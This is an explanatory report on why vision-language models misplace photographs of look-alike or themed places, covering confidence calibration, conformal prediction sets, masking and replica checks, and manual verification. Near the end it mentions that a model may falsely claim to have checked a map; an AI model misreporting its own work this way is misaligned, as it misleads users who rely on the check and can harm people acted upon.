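A VLM's stated confidence needs to be tested separately for each model, because it may rank answers well for one and poorly for another. *From Pixels to Places* found that answers given with higher confidence were generally more accurate for GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, confidence was not comparable between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most confident and o3 the least, yet they had similar median errors on one of the two datasets (4.2 km and 8.2 km).

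In a more recent test by Zhang and Wang, models checked whether a photograph came from a named place. The median confidence was 0.85 when a model wrongly accepted a claim and 0.95 when it rightly accepted one. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best of the five models at telling true claims from false ones, but it stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 97.6% of the false claims it accepted. Only Claude Opus 5 gave most of its wrong acceptances a lower confidence, with a median of 0.60. Filtering by confidence would therefore be more useful for Opus 5's answers than for Gemini's. The false places were all within 6 km of the true ones, so the test gives little evidence about mistakes between countries.

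Prompt instructions can make the problem worse. One prompt from Shi and colleagues reserves confidence of 0.90 to 1.00 for places with a visible sign, an unambiguous landmark or a distinctive shopfront, and asks for other possible locations only when confidence falls below a threshold. The scale makes sense for measuring how precise an answer is, but a copied landmark could qualify for the top band, and the model would then not list the alternatives that might reveal the copy. Asking for alternatives every time would be safer.

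Training a model to state better confidence may not fix this. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) train a model to give separate confidence values for what it sees and how it reasons. They estimate visual confidence partly from how much the output changes when they alter the picture. For the Foshan street, high visual confidence could be justified because the lanterns and signs are there, but reasoning confidence would need to be low because they do not establish that the street is in Japan.

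The method improved calibration on 13 general benchmarks. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that when researchers varied the model's description of what it saw, its stated confidence barely changed in about 64–73% of cases before the training and 70–79% after it. A model could therefore describe a Guangdong number plate and remain just as confident that the photo was taken in Tokyo.

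### A set of places with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible places and guarantees how often the true one will be in it. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the general procedure, which works with any trained classifier but needs extra photographs with known locations, called the calibration set.

In a simple version, each calibration photograph gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true country. With 999 photographs and a target of 90%, the user sorts these scores and takes the 900th smallest, q. For a new photograph, the set contains every country whose probability is at least 1 − q. If Y is the true country, C(X) is the set for photograph X and α is the accepted failure rate, the guarantee is:

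P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) uses the same rule with a VLM that matches pictures of rooms to descriptions. For geolocation, suppose q is 0.93, so the set includes every country with a probability of at least 7%. A forest near a border might produce a set with both Portugal and Spain, showing the user that either country is plausible. The Foshan street, at 95% for Japan and 3% for China, would produce a set containing only Japan. A stricter target might lower the cut-off to 2% and add China, but it would also lengthen the sets for many ordinary photographs.

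The guarantee assumes that the new photograph and the calibration photographs are like random draws from the same collection. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* notes that spatial data violate this assumption because neighbouring places resemble each other. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across photographs. The invented figures below meet a 90% target exactly.

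| Photographs | Number | True country in the set | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 9,900 | 8,980 | 90.7% |
| Look-alike scenes | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90.0% |

Medical researchers have found the same pattern in real data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested prediction sets on photographs of skin conditions. The sets met the overall guarantee, but they included the correct diagnosis more often than the target rate for harmless moles and less often for melanomas. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found similar gaps for high-risk groups in predictions about Alzheimer's disease.

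One remedy is to calibrate each class separately. If the classes are countries, this could guarantee that the prediction sets include China for 90% of photographs taken there. Nearly all of those photographs would still show ordinary Chinese streets, so the sets could omit China for every Japanese-themed street and still meet the guarantee. A separate threshold for themed streets would address that, but the system would first have to recognise them, which is the original problem.

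Rare groups also provide too few calibration photographs. According to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025), separate thresholds for rare classes can be very noisy and often lead to overly large prediction sets. Small calibration sets can also cause noticeable departures from the target hit rate (*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, 2026). For a 90% target, the actual hit rate typically varies by about one percentage point with 1,000 calibration photographs and about six with 20. The repair proposed in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* did not reach its target for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

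*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) groups inputs by their features, so the groups don't have to be named in advance. But this could put a look-alike scene in the same group as the original, where photographs of the original would again set the threshold. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) lets uncertainty vary from place to place, but it is meant for predictions about known locations. In geolocation the location is unknown, so a user can't simply look up how uncertain the model is there.

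Some methods return an area on a sphere instead of a list of countries. *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds* (2026) draws circular regions that grow where predictions are harder, and tests them on synthetic data. A circle centred on Tokyo would need a radius of about 2,900 km to reach Foshan. It would also contain all of Japan and Korea and much of eastern China, so a list of separate places would be more useful for this mistake.

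Better calibrated scores do not necessarily shorten the sets. For medical images, *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that temperature scaling did not shorten them.

### Checks that look for a copy

Masking the conspicuous features and asking again can expose a wrong answer. In the earlier invented example, covering only the Japanese signs left Japan as the answer, but covering everything that fits the Japanese theme would leave only the menu and lower Japan's probability to 5%.

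Masking a landmark would also remove evidence from a photo of a real Tokyo street, so a drop in confidence is not enough to identify a copy. A new answer that names a specific country and cites a visible clue, such as a Guangdong license plate, would be a better warning. Zhou and colleagues showed that masking a landmark can improve the standing of the true location, but they did not test whether it can be used to detect wrong answers. Masking also can't help when a photo is cropped so tightly that only the landmark is visible.

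A user could ask for the best case against the answer by writing, "Suppose this photograph was not taken in Japan. Where was it taken, and which visible details support that?" For geolocation, this is only a proposal. The closest test is *CHASE* (2026), which keeps competing explanations of incomplete evidence in scientific images. When answering 80% of cases, it did 28.3 percentage points better than a comparable ensemble on a measure of whether it abstained on the right ones, but its error rate on the cases it answered was nearly the same.

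A model can argue against almost anything, so the details it cites matter more than how persuasive it sounds. In the evidence checklist that Zhang and Wang tried, the models could write "not visible" for any type of clue. They did so for 21–30% of the entries on vegetation but never for architecture. The user learns little from a case against Tokyo that rests on "southern Chinese architecture", but can check one that rests on a number plate by enlarging the plate and reading it.

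Giving the model more views may also help. Another paper called *GeoAgent* (2026), not the one by Jin and colleagues, let VLMs move through a scene for up to eight steps. It reports that exploration helped when the first guess was roughly right, and that models were otherwise poor at correcting themselves. But it groups runs by whether the final answer was right, so runs in which a model corrected itself count as successes. The comparison therefore understates how much exploration helps after a bad first guess.

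**A program could check the answer against a list of replicas.** If a model answers "Eiffel Tower, Paris", the program could look up the tower's known copies and ask which site best fits the surroundings. It would then consider Las Vegas and Tianducheng even if the model had given them almost no probability. The check would also flag every picture of the real tower, but the follow-up question would be narrow and often easy to answer.

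Such a list would work less well for Ichiban Street, which imitates Japanese streets in general. An entry would have to link any shopping street that looks Japanese to themed streets elsewhere, and the list would miss new or little-known ones. The list is also a proposal, and its value would depend on how complete it was.

**Checking the fixed layout can expose a wrong answer.** Designers can import signs and lanterns, but they rarely reproduce the positions of the surrounding buildings, junctions and hills. Street-level or satellite images can show whether those features fit the proposed location. *GeoSearch* (2026) combines reverse image search with image matching and tests this on ordinary photographs. Its failures include pictures of similar structures in several places, for which web searches returned ambiguous results. Matching only the imitated part of a scene could fail in the same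 way.

The first guess can also limit which places the system compares with the image. In *VLM-Guided Visual Place Recognition for Planet-Scale Geo-Localization* (2025), a VLM's estimate determines which part of the map is searched, and the final ranking favours matches near that estimate. If the estimate is Tokyo, the system may never compare the image with the correct street in Foshan. Also searching around each plausible copy would avoid this.

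Shadows can help catch a wrong answer because the designer of a look-alike place cannot copy the sun's position. Zhang and Wang describe a 2018 method by Li and others that infers that position from a single shadow and compares it with the claimed time and place. It correctly flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs. At solar noon on an equinox, a 2-metre post casts a shadow of about 1.4 metres in Tokyo and 0.85 metres in Foshan. The check needs sunlight, a reliable time and a measurable shadow, and the 91.5% figure does not come from tests on look-alike scenes.

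### When is a warning worth a person's time?

Suppose 10,000 photographs include 100 look-alike scenes, and an automatic detector catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 photographs. A person would have to check 575 photographs, of which 80, or 14%, are look-alike scenes. The detector would miss the other 20 look-alike scenes. The detector's rates are invented, but the table shows how much the workload depends on the false alarm rate and on how common look-alike scenes are.

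| Look-alike scenes in 10,000 photographs | False alarm rate | Photographs flagged | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 575 | 80 (14%) |
| 100 | 1% | 179 | 80 (45%) |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,250 | 800 (64%) |

At five minutes per photograph, checking the first row would take 48 hours, or 36 minutes for each look-alike scene found. Not every look-alike scene is an error. If the model had already named the right country for 70% of the 80 scenes, about 24 would be errors, and each error found would take two hours of checking.

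That would be too much work for someone sorting holiday pictures. It could be reasonable for a newsroom if a wrong published location would take more than two hours to correct or would harm someone. The detector is much better than random checking, since 575 randomly chosen photographs would contain only about six look-alike scenes.

A second automatic check could reduce the work. If it had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, applying it to the 575 photographs would leave 64 real cases and about 25 false alarms. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a very good copy may get past both checks.

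### Checking by hand

People were tracing photographs to look-alike places long before geolocation models existed. *GeoRC* describes the case of Frederick Cook, who offered a photograph as proof of his claim to have climbed Denali in Alaska. In 1956, Washburn traced the photograph to a different mountain, which helped discredit the claim. The method relied on fixed terrain, which is much harder to imitate than a sign or a costume.

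A person checking the Foshan photograph could work similarly. They would set aside the lanterns, shop signs and other features a designer could have installed, then look for the original photograph and its surroundings. They would compare several fixed features, including their order and spacing, with images of a specific street. One matching roof is weak evidence, but a matching row of buildings with the same junction and skyline is much stronger. A second person should make the comparison without knowing the first person's answer.

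They would also have to open the map themselves, because a model may falsely claim to have checked one. A model's guess can still be a starting point for the search, and the best models in Postma and Ramalho's October test often guessed close to the right place.

A location should need stronger proof when police or soldiers might act on it, because a mistake could harm someone who never saw the model's answer. A model's confirmation is weak support. Suppose an analyst asks a model about each of ten candidate buildings within a few kilometres of each other, one of which is correct. In Zhang and Wang's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true claims and 35.1% of false ones. At those rates, a building that Gemini accepted would have a 23% chance of being the right one. For Opus 5, which accepted fewer claims of both kinds, the chance would be 29%.
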